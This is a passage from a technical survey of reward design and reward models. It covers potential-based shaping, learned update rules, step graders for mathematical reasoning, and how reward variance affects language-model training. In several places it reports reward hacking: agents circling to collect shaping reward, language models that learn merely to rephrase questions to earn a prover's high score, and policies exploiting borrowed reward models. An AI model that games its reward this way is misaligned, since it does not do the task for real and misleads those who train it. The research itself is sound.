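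When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. It would have eaten 60.5 by moving at random. The program predicted food where the bird had found it before, so the bird got stuck. The best reward the researchers found put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on taking actions that the bird had not taken recently from its current square. With this reward, the bird searched the corridors systematically and ate 408.7 worms.

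The other experiment limited the agent's time to learn. The agent had to find two boxes, open one and eat the food immediately, before the food escaped, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of its 20,000-step life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards. The best one penalised hunger less when a box opened, which was enough to make the agent practise opening the empty boxes, so it had already learned how by the time the food arrived.

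Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm, varied how far ahead it planned from zero to nine steps, and searched for a new reward at each depth. An altered reward could not help a bird that didn't plan at all, and it was no better than the true reward at eight steps or more, when the bird could plan a route to any worm. In between, it helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. Because each depth had its own reward, the experiment doesn't show how a far-sighted bird would do with a reward tuned for a short-sighted one.

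The same paper does include a small test of reuse. In one grid, the bird's location sensor could not distinguish two squares in a dark room. In another, a fan blew the bird away from the worm. The bird's model of the world was wrong in both grids, and the best rewards discouraged it from going where its predictions had often failed. When Sorg and colleagues used the dark-room reward in the windy grid, the bird ate 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 under the reward tuned for the windy grid and 0.034 under the true reward.

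The same bird, with the same weakness, was used in both grids, so this shows reuse across environments but not across agents. The last experiment, in which a learner swings a two-jointed arm above a line, gives slight evidence of reuse across agents. It varied how finely the learner divided up the arm's possible positions and speeds when estimating values. The best reward was about the same at every setting, although it didn't help at the coarsest. A tuned reward may therefore suit other agents with similar limits.

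### Potential-based shaping

Much like the agent that shuttles between squares 3 and 4, a simulated cyclist in a well-known example was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again and again. The shaping bonus from the section on imitation, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, prevents this by subtracting reward when the agent goes back.

In the row of squares, let the potential $\Phi$ be 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the numbered squares and 0 elsewhere, add the bonus to the true reward, and set $\gamma$ to 1. Moving from square 3 to square 4 now earns 1 and moving back loses 1, so going back and forth earns nothing. The two-step agent still heads right, because two steps that way earn 2 and the snack earns 1. At square 4, eating the meal earns 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent eats it. Agents that look further ahead also eat the meal.

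*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. It also proved that if a bonus on moves between states lacks this form, then for some environment and true reward, the best policy with the bonus is suboptimal without it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later identified all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

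The theorem concerns the best possible policy, which a limited agent may never find. Suppose the two-step agent starts on square 3, and the potential is 12 on square 1 and 0 everywhere else. Eating the meal earns 10, but moving two squares to the left earns 12, so the agent skips a meal it would have eaten without the bonus. The bonus doesn't mislead an agent that plans to the end of the episode, because that agent foresees losing the 12 points when it leaves square 1.

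Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) show in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that, for an agent that plans a fixed number of steps, shaping has the same effect as adding an estimate of how good the final state is. A chess program makes this kind of estimate when it stops searching and evaluates the position. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how much each action is worth. Shaping therefore speeds up learning when those estimates are good and slows it when they are bad, because the learner has to unlearn them.

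Either kind of initial estimate loses its influence with enough learning. Singh and colleagues point out that shaping therefore couldn't have solved their two problems. The bird had to keep exploring for its whole life, and the other agent had to keep opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps.

If short foresight is an agent's only limitation, the right potential corrects it completely, so the designer doesn't need a reward that would mislead a stronger agent. But practical planners have other weaknesses, such as estimating the chances of different outcomes from a few random samples. Sorg and colleagues tested such planners in small mazes with pits. Those with an unrestricted learned reward behaved almost optimally at every planning depth, while those limited to potential-based rewards did worse. A designer has to choose between a bonus that remains safe for better agents and one that can correct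 more of the present agent's faults. Even the safe bonus assumes that the environment stays the same, as the example of the robot with the swapped charger and dead end showed.

Novelty bonuses usually lack this protection. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), one such bonus led agents in Montezuma's Revenge to repeatedly seek danger, a habit known as "dancing with skulls".

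### Carrying rewards over to new tasks and new learners

Trying thousands of rewards for every task takes a lot of computation. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) introduced a method that adjusts the reward gradually while the agent acts, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. In *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*, Guo, Singh and Lewis (2013) then asked whether an agent facing a long series of tasks could reuse the results of earlier adjustments.

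In the main experiment, an agent in a small maze earns points for eating and loses points whenever its shelter is broken, in amounts that vary from task to task. The agent looks only two steps ahead, and its altered reward includes a bonus or penalty for visiting places it hasn't been to recently. A bonus works best when food matters most, because the agent needs to search, while a penalty is better when the shelter matters most, because the agent should stay near it.

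After each task, a program records the true reward and the altered reward that the agent ended up with. It uses these pairs to predict a good starting reward for the next task, which the agent then continues to adjust. In tests with average task lengths of 50, 200 and 500 steps, starting from the predicted reward always worked better than starting from the true reward or the previous task's final reward. Starting from the previous task's final reward was better than starting from the true reward when tasks lasted about 50 steps, but worse at about 500, when the agent had time to find a good reward by itself. The predicted reward also gave the best results in a simulated computer network, including against a method that reuses policies.

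All of this reuse was by the same kind of agent, but Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) tested a learned reward on different kinds in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* An intrinsic reward guides learning rather than defining the task. Theirs came from a network with a memory of everything the agent had done in its lifetime. To train the network, they repeatedly started a new agent with a random policy, let it learn from the intrinsic reward, and worked backwards through the agent's updates to find changes to the reward that would have raised the agent's true score over its whole lifetime.

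One of their grid worlds has three objects, A, B and C, whose values stay fixed during an agent's life but differ between lives. B is always bad, and either A or C may be the best. The learned reward led agents to try A and C in the first few episodes, then keep returning to whichever was better.

Zheng and colleagues trained this reward with agents that used an actor-critic algorithm, but it also helped agents that used Q-learning, which chooses actions by estimating their values. It worked, too, for agents whose controls were reversed, so that "left" moved them right, and for agents with four extra diagonal moves. Two methods that transfer a policy instead of a reward did poorly with the reversed controls. When nothing changed, however, one of these methods, RL², did better than the learned reward, since its agents didn't have to learn how to move around from scratch.

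The learned reward worked better with new agents than the formula for the optimal reward might suggest. This is partly because the reward depends on where the agent goes and not on which control it uses, as Zheng and colleagues note. Averaging over many random starting policies during training may also have helped, as may the network's memory, which lets it react to what a new agent has already tried. However, these are small grid worlds with simple agents, and both learning algorithms could solve the task. An agent with a different weakness, such as the two-step planner, would be a harder test.

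### Learned loss functions and update rules

Researchers can also learn the loss function, the quantity that a learner's updates reduce. A reward scores outcomes, and an existing algorithm then determines how to change the policy. A learned loss replaces part of that algorithm, so it might seem more likely than a reward to depend on the learner.

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) trains agents with many variants of a loss network and repeatedly shifts the network toward the variants that produce better agents. Agents learned faster with the evolved loss than with a standard method, and the loss also worked on some tasks outside the range used to evolve it. But the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the method works for only a small family of tasks at a time. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) reported that attempts to discover whole algorithms with little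 built-in structure had not yet succeeded.

*DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, succeeded at a much larger scale. Its update rule is a network that takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces training targets for the agent. Some of the predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so the search can determine how they are used. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns with the same rule. The program estimates how changes to the rule would affect the agents' performance and adjusts the rule to improve that performance.

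After the search, the rule is frozen and used to train new agents from scratch, so this is a large-scale retraining test. One version, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested it without further adjustment on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games with very different images and controls. They then added those collections to the search to make Disco103, and tested both versions on three more games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The rules matched or beat leading hand-designed algorithms on several of these benchmarks. They also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more training data than those used in the search, and they improved as the search included more environments.

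DiscoRL's success is the strongest evidence in this section that something learned with one set of learners can serve others. The variety of training environments probably matters a great deal, though they need not be the same type as the final task. Gaspard (2026) notes in *GREMLIN* that an earlier learned rule transferred from simple environments, such as grid worlds, to Atari. However, DiscoRL's rule still receives the true reward from each new environment, so it only needs to have learned how to pursue a reward. A frozen reward model has to supply the goal itself, so DiscoRL's success tells us little about whether such a model can be reused.

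Disco103 does not outperform standard algorithms on every task. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, compared them on small tasks. Disco103 scored 0.94 in a continuous ball-catching game, while DQN, a well-known form of Q-learning, scored 0.77, but DQN led by 0.96 to 0.73 in a tracking task. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) finds that when agents learn alongside partners, Disco103 responds to changes in the partners differently from a standard hand-designed method, and that retuning Disco103's settings makes little difference.

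Luo also examined a part of the rule that does adapt to one learner. The network's weights are frozen, but its internal memory builds up while an agent trains. Luo copied this memory from one agent to a new one whose rewards were a million times smaller. The new agent scored 0.53 out of 1 when the memory could keep changing, and 0.02 when Luo reset it to the copied version after every update. When the memory came from an agent with rewards of the same size, the new agent scored about 0.9 either way, so holding the memory fixed did harm only when it came from an agent in different conditions.

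## Critics and step graders that estimate one model's chances of success

A critic predicts how well one particular policy will do from a given point, so it depends on that policy even more directly than the tuned rewards in the previous section depend on theirs. Many networks that grade language models' reasoning are critics in this sense. Their makers usually call them reward models, which makes it easy to forget that they predict one particular model's success.

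### One half-finished proof with two correct values

A critic learns a value function. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the total reward that $\pi$ will earn on average if it continues from $s$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Bigr]$$

For a language model, the state is the problem plus everything written so far. If the only reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, the value is the probability that the model finishes correctly.

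Suppose half a proof reduces a problem to one difficult inequality. A strong model completes the proof from there 90% of the time and a weak model 10% of the time, so the half-finished proof has a value of 0.9 for the strong model and 0.1 for the weak one. Both values are correct, and more data would not make them agree.

A wrong prediction hurts training because many algorithms subtract the critic's prediction from each result and reinforce whatever did better than predicted. The weak model gets 0.9 for a success and −0.1 for a failure with its own critic, but 0.1 and −0.9 with the strong model's critic. In the simplest algorithms, this doesn't change the average direction of the updates, because the same number is subtracted from every result. But it makes the updates much noisier, raising the average squared signal from 0.09 to 0.73.

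### Labelling steps by finishing the solution

A program can easily check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but the answer doesn't show where a ten-step solution went wrong. A process reward model grades every step, whereas an outcome reward model grades only the finished solution. These step grades can help choose between solutions, steer a search away from bad partial solutions, or serve as rewards in training. People can label the steps, but doing so is slow and takes skill.

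In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human annotators with a language model they call the completer. They cut a solution off after some step, have the completer write several endings, and check the final answers against the known one. The step's soft label is the share of endings that are correct, and its hard label is 1 if any ending is correct and 0 otherwise. If two of eight endings are correct, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

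The soft label is an estimate of the completer's value function. The hard label also depends on the completer, although it looks more like a judgment of the step itself. If a completer succeeds with probability $p$ and writes eight endings, the hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. For the half-finished proof, that probability is almost 100% with the strong model and 57% with the weak one. A strong completer can also recover from a wrong step. If it does so 30% of the time, the step has a 94% chance of being labelled good.

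Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps by hand to check the automatic labels. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four endings per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. The hard labels became less accurate with more endings per step, which they attribute to false positives. Larger completers gave soft labels closer to the human ones. A completer that had not trained on the test questions did much worse.

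For the main dataset, a smaller completer, LLemma-7B, wrote eight endings per step. A grader trained on the resulting hard labels still improved other models on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, and LLaMA2-7B's from 19.2% to 21.6%.

But the grader became less useful as Mistral-7B improved. Before this training, choosing the solution the grader rated highest out of 256 gave the right answer on 37.3% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. Afterwards, majority voting did better, with 42.3% to the grader's 41.1%, although the grader stayed ahead on easier problems. Wang and colleagues think the original grader was not good enough for the stronger model. The training may also have made the grader less useful by rewarding Mistral-7B for writing solutions that this grader rates highly.

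### Valid steps and promising steps

Checking a final answer doesn't depend on a particular policy, and neither does a human marker's judgement that a step follows from the ones before it. Dividing by zero, for example, is invalid whichever model continues the solution. But a grader trained on human labels can still depend on which model wrote the solutions in its training data. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, a large human-labelled dataset, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is one reason a grader trained on it did worse than theirs on solutions from LLaMA models. Their dataset was also four times as large as PRM800K.

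Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the possible sources of labels. They tested how well each grader found the first wrong step in a solution, and how often its favourite among eight solutions had the right answer:

| Source of the step labels | Labelled examples | Finding errors (F1 score) | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
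| Success rates of a completer | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judgements by a large language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human judgements | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors but the worst for choosing solutions. However, the differences in the last column are small, and majority voting beat all three graders with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps, because the best-of-eight test counts them as successes. The success rates may also have suited the model that wrote the eight solutions, since it and the completers all belonged to the Qwen2.5-Math family.

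The completer's labels were worst on hard problems, because a completer often fails on these even after a valid step, and its label then counts against the step. On the olympiad-level Omni-MATH set, the grader trained on the completer's labels scored 19.8 for finding errors, while the one trained on human labels scored 44.3. On the much easier GSM8K set, the grader trained on the completer's labels scored higher, 74.0 to 68.2.

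Zhang and colleagues improved the labels by keeping only solutions where the completer and the language-model judge agreed on the location of the error. A grader trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

### Scoring a step by another model's progress

A grader that is good at finding errors may not be the best one for improving a model. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, point out that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer. They score a step by how much it changes the chance of success:

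$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$$

$V^\mu(s)$ is the chance of success of a model $\mu$, called the prover, before step $a$, and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is its chance after the step. The prover is a different model from the base model $\pi$ that is being improved. The full score of a step is $Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$, the base model's own chance of success plus the prover's progress weighted by $\alpha$.

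Progress matters in a search because a step can lower the chance of success and still leave it higher than in other partial solutions. Suppose one step lowers the chance from 60% to 55%, while a step in another partial solution raises it from 30% to 50%. A search that keeps only the partial solution with the higher chance will keep the harmful step. If the prover's chances are the same as the base model's, any $\alpha$ above 0.2 reverses that choice.

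Using the base model as its own prover adds nothing in training, because standard algorithms already reward steps that improve the model's own chances. A very weak or very strong prover doesn't help either, because the first fails and the second succeeds whatever the step was.

One way to build provers of different strengths is to give the base model $K$ attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. If the base model's chance is $q$, the prover's is $1-(1-q)^K$. Suppose a good step leaves the base model with a 30% chance and a bad one with 10%:

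| Prover's attempts | Chance after the good step | Chance after the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

This depends on reward variance, which here means the spread of the prover's scores over the steps that the base model is likely to take. The theorem in *Rewarding Progress* also requires that the prover not rank those steps too differently from the base model. For example, starting on an advanced technique may improve a strong prover's chances but ruin those of a base model that cannot carry it out.

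Setlur and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, training networks to predict the provers' progress. In searches with the 2-billion model, a prover that made four attempts worked better than one that made two or 32. When they tried the three models as provers for one another, the 9-billion model was the best prover for the 2-billion model, and the 27-billion model was the best for the 9-billion model. The 27-billion model did better with the weaker 9-billion model as its prover than with itself. Searching with the four-attempt provers was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among finished solutions, and 1.5 to 5 times as efficient with computation.

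Progress scores also worked in reinforcement learning, where they raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and needed only about a fifth or a sixth as much training data. The smallest model was the best prover for both base models in this test. Those base models overtook their provers within a few updates, yet the frozen progress scores kept helping. So a critic of one model can train another, even a better one, if its scores distinguish the steps that the other model takes. How to choose provers for a base model that keeps changing is still an open question, and Setlur and colleagues were unable to test updating the prover during training.

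They did find a case where using a strong prover seriously harmed training. When they rewarded each step by the prover's chance of success after it, without subtracting the chance before it, the trained models learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover is still likely to solve a restated problem, so every restatement got a high score. Subtracting the prover's chance before the step would have brought that score close to zero.

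### Graders applied to other models' solutions

Setlur and colleagues chose another model's success rates deliberately. Many people do so without thinking about it when they download a step grader and apply it to their own model. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error into two parts. If $r$ is the grader's score, $q_{\text{old}}$ the success rate of the model that supplied the labels and $q_{\text{new}}$ that of the new model, then

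$$r - q_{\text{new}} = (r - q_{\text{old}}) + (q_{\text{old}} - q_{\text{new}})$$

Suppose the strong model supplied the labels and the grader gives the half-finished proof 0.85. The grader's error for the weak model is then 0.75, the sum of 0.80 from the change of model and −0.05 from imperfect training, which is the only part that better training can remove.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured such errors by having six models finish partial solutions many times. Their main grader, a strong open model from the Qwen family, tended to overestimate success. On MATH problems, its average calibration error was 0.28 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.10 for a Qwen model with 7 billion. On harder problems from the AIME competition, the errors were larger for five of the six models, and the weakest model no longer had the largest error.

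These errors matter when the score determines how many attempts a model gets. To have a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, a model that succeeds 90% of the time needs two attempts, while one that succeeds 10% of the time needs 44. Before a model has written anything, the grader's only input is the question, so it gives every model the same score. In the MATH test, it allotted each model about one attempt per question, out of a maximum of 64. The small Llama model got 23% of the problems right with that allotment, compared with 48% when it used all 64 attempts.

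Park and colleagues corrected this by having each model finish partial solutions to 500 training questions and retraining the grader's output layer on the results. With the corrected grader, the small Llama model used 64% of the full budget and got 46% right, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used 23%of the full budget.

As they note, ranking solutions requires only the right order, not accurate probabilities. But the right order can also differ between models. A strong model might succeed 95% of the time with an elegant approach and 85% with a plodding one, while a weak model succeeds 5% of the time with the elegant approach and 40% with the plodding one. Rescaling the strong model's scores would leave the elegant approach ranked first, which is the wrong order for the weak model.

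*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on this harder job of guiding a search. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions, searches guided by the *Math-Shepherd* grader and by two graders from the RLHFlow project did worse than majority voting. Those guided by the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math graders improved considerably with more compute.

None of these graders had learned from Llama-3.1's solutions, so a mismatch alone cannot explain why some failed. The RLHFlow graders started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's weights, but their training solutions came from Mistral and DeepSeek models. Graders that were better at finding errors in general also tended to guide searches better. The weaker graders usually did less harm when they only chose among finished solutions, because a search can permanently discard a good partial solution that gets a bad score. Liu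 and colleagues also show a case where one RLHFlow grader favoured short responses that led to a wrong answer.

Qiao and colleagues found that overestimation also occurs with models that read images. They train several scoring heads, give more weight to those that fit held-out data, and then shift weight towards the lower scores. With InternVL3-8B, this cut the average calibration error from 0.257 to 0.186 and raised best-of-16 accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%. Favouring low scores makes sense when the new model is weaker than the one used to produce the labels, but it would probably make the estimates worse for a stronger model, whose chances the old labels understate.

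Step graders can also transfer well without correction. *HumblePRM* (2026) trains models to hold back when an image leaves a situation ambiguous. Its step graders, Qwen models with 0.8 billion parameters, also worked unchanged for training Gemma 4 E4B, a larger model from another family. Gemma's score on ambiguous images rose from 59.0% to 63.6%, while training with an outcome reward model lowered it to 55.4%.

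### Value models that take the policy as an input

Researchers can give a critic information about the model it is evaluating, so that they don't have to correct the critic for each new model. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a value model a record of 256 questions that a policy has attempted, with the result of each attempt. The value model uses this record to predict the policy's chance of success on a new question. When the policy changes, the user replaces the record without changing the value model's weights.

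The training data came from three language models, each saved about 247 times during reinforcement learning. A value model can reduce its error considerably by inferring the policy's overall strength from the record and ignoring the new question. To discourage this shortcut, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for ranking two questions wrongly for the same policy, because knowing the policy's overall strength doesn't help to rank them.

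On questions that neither value model had trained on, V0 ranked a question the policy could solve above one it couldn't about 70% of the time. An ordinary critic, updated along with the policy, did so 51% to 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the test could include questions from earlier in training, the ordinary critic reached 83% to 90% and V0 88% to 91%. The ordinary critic had apparently learned a lot about particular questions but little about the policy's general ability. V0 also stayed accurate on models stronger than those it was trained on.

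A frozen value model can still be wrong about unfamiliar questions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, treat its prediction as a first guess and check it against a few fresh attempts by the current policy. With rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the weight on the fresh attempts is

$$w = \frac{d}{d + 1/k}, \qquad d = \max\bigl(0,\ (\bar v - V)^2 - 1/k\bigr)$$

where $V$ is the predicted average reward, $\bar v$ the average reward of the fresh attempts and $k$ their number. Suppose $V$ is 0.5, meaning a 75% chance of success, and the policy makes four attempts. If two succeed, $\bar v$ is 0. That is within the range of ordinary luck, so $w$ is 0 and the prediction stands. If all four fail, $w$ is 0.89 and the combined estimate drops to −0.83. A serious conflict also triggers more attempts. On six mathematics benchmarks, this method did better than GRPO, a common algorithm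 that relies on fresh attempts alone.

These models still predict one policy's success, but the user now supplies the policy. V0's main limitation is that it scores only the question at the start, so it can't yet replace a grader that scores half-finished solutions.

### Reusing a distilled critic

Many step graders are distilled critics, and what a new user can learn from their scores depends on what their training labels recorded. *SCAN* (2025) describes one line of work as distilling large models' ability to detect errors into smaller graders. A grader trained on such judgements scores the work itself, but it also picks up the larger model's mistakes, as do the judges of whole responses discussed in a later section.

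When a grader is trained to predict a model's success rate, its scores depend on both the steps so far and that model's ability to finish the solution. A score of 0.3 halfway through may mean that the last step contains an error, or that every step is valid but the model often fails to finish from there. Another model may finish more reliably from the same valid steps, but an error would still be an error whichever model continued. The score doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so it helps to judge separately whether each step is valid.

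The score depends less on the completer as the solution proceeds. At the bare question, the correct score depends entirely on which model will answer. Once the final answer is written, the correct score is the same for every model, either 1 or 0. A distilled critic's late scores should therefore carry over to a new model better than its early ones, provided that the new model's solutions resemble those the critic learned from. High scores from a weak completer should also carry over well to a stronger model, which can probably finish whatever the weak one could. Low scores are less reliable, because the stronger model may succeed where the completer failed.

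Some of the old data therefore remains useful after the model is replaced. The problems, the answer key and the judgements of validity remain correct, and the new model can finish the saved partial solutions to provide new success rates. It should also write some solutions of its own, since it may make new mistakes or find new methods.

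## Reward models that teach one language model and not another

A reward model that scores finished responses should be easier to reuse than a critic, because its scores don't depend on any model's ability to finish a response. Some developers therefore use a public reward model that does well on a benchmark instead of training their own. But the same reward model can provide a much more useful learning signal for one language model than for another, as Razin and colleagues have shown mathematically.

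### Accuracy and reward variance

Benchmarks usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores three responses 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 is as accurate as one that scores them 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500.

Reward variance measures those distances. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reward model $r$, it is

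$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[(r(x,y) - V)^2\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\bigl[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\bigr]$$

where $V$ is the policy's average score on the prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are two responses drawn independently from the policy. Because the average is over the policy's own responses, those it almost never writes contribute almost nothing, whatever their scores.

### Why a small spread slows training

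Language models usually train on a reward by policy gradient. The algorithm samples responses and makes the ones that score above average more likely. To see how variance affects this, suppose that the policy has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for every possible response, and that a higher logit makes a response more likely. Raising the logit of response $y$ slightly changes the policy's average score at the rate

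$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

This product is close to zero if the policy rarely writes $y$, or if $y$ scores about average. When reward variance is low, every response is rare, scores about average, or both. Small changes to the policy then barely affect its average score, so the objective is nearly flat and training starts slowly.

A slow start need not mean slow training, because the slope could get steeper after a few steps. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't do so quickly, since low variance also limits how fast the slope changes. They conclude that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount satisfies

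$$t \;\ge\; C \times (\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

Here the variance is the starting policy's, averaged over the training prompts. The constant $C$ depends on the size of the improvement, the length of the responses and how much the network's outputs change when its weights change. The bound applies whether one measures the improvement by the reward model or by the true reward. It is only a minimum, and training may take much longer.

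The variances in the earlier example of two language models, 0.0001 and 0.16, differ by a factor of 1,600. The cube root of 1,600 is about 12, so if $C$ is the same for both models, the minimum training time is about 12 times as long for the model with the lower variance. For a policy with a separate logit for every response, the power in the proof is −1/2, and the ratio becomes 40.

Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it doesn't seem to solve the problem. The algorithm estimates the slope from a few sampled responses, and larger scores amplify the noise in that estimate along with the slope. When Razin and colleagues rescaled the scores in preliminary experiments, their results followed the same pattern as before.

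### Two good answers

Therefore, even a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to generate. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks almost every pair of responses incorrectly can improve the policy faster, provided that it scores one good response far above the rest and the policy already generates that response sometimes.

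They also prove that different starting policies can need different reward models. Suppose a prompt has two equally excellent answers, A and B. One language model writes A 20% of the time and B once in 10,000 responses, while another does the reverse. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and another gives B a score of 1 and everything else −1. The reward variances are:

| Starting policy | Reward model that favours A | Reward model that favours B |
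|---|---|---|
| Writes A 20% of the time and B 0.01% | 0.64 | 0.0004 |
| Writes A 0.01% of the time and B 20% | 0.0004 | 0.64 |

Each policy learns quickly from the reward model that favours the answer it already writes. The other reward model favours an answer the policy almost never writes, and the rarer that answer is, the longer the policy takes to learn it, with no upper limit. The two reward models are equally accurate, so a developer can't choose between them by comparing their accuracy.

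Both of these reward models give the lowest score to an excellent answer, which is an obvious fault. A reward model that gave 1 to both A and B would work for either policy. The theorem therefore does not rule out reward models that suit many learners, but such a model has to separate good responses from bad ones among those each learner actually writes.

The proofs about accurate reward models and different starting policies apply only to policies with a separate logit for every response, which real language models don't have. The −1/3 bound does apply to ordinary language models, but like the other results, it assumes that training follows the exact slope.

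### Reward models trained on a policy's own responses

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on example responses and then trained it with several reward models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement to provide the "true" reward.

Five of the reward models were trained on ArmoRM's preferences between pairs of responses. The Pythia policy generated both responses for some prompts, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. The sixth reward model used ArmoRM's own scores but divided them by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This kept the responses to each prompt in the same order, so the model was perfectly accurate, but it removed nearly all of the spread in scores on those prompts.

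| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy pairs for 100% of prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, with reduced spread | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

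The researchers put all the scores on a common scale with a total variance of 1. A reward variance of 0.630 therefore means about 63% of the variance was between responses to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, and a policy can't learn from that because it doesn't choose its prompts.

The perfectly accurate model with a variance of 0.111 raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. At first, even ArmoRM's unaltered scores were less effective than those of a reward model trained to imitate them. But with longer training on an imitation, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. The accurate reward models also changed the policy less for the same improvement.

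Of the five reward models, the one trained with no on-policy pairs is most like one borrowed from another project. It was the most accurate on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on Pythia's own responses, and its reward variance was half that of the model trained entirely on Pythia's responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. A network trained on few of a policy's responses scores them less accurately and gives them more similar rewards, so dependence by data and dependence by learning signal occur together here.

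Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the early rise in the score used for training, and 0.83 with the early rise in the true reward. In repeats with a smaller Pythia model, the correlation with the early rise in the true reward was only 0.26 to 0.41. Variance therefore predicts how fast the training score will rise better than it predicts whether the responses will improve. Averaging variance with accuracy usually predicted the true improvement better.

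### Public reward models

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six language models with each of four public reward models. The table gives the gains in true reward, along with each reward model's score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark:

| Language model | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | *90.9* | *88.4* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
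| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The reward models ranked differently in usefulness depending on the language model. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best of the four for Llama-3.2-1B and the worst for the Instruct version of the same model. The benchmark was still of some use, since its top-ranked reward model gave the largest gain for four of the six language models. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, including all those in the last row.

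High variance isn't enough if the reward model is inaccurate. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance of the four reward models with every language model, and its own score always rose the most. But it was also the least accurate, so much of that rise was not real improvement. With Llama-3.2-1B, its score rose by 0.90 and the true reward by 0.27.

### Benchmark scores and lineage

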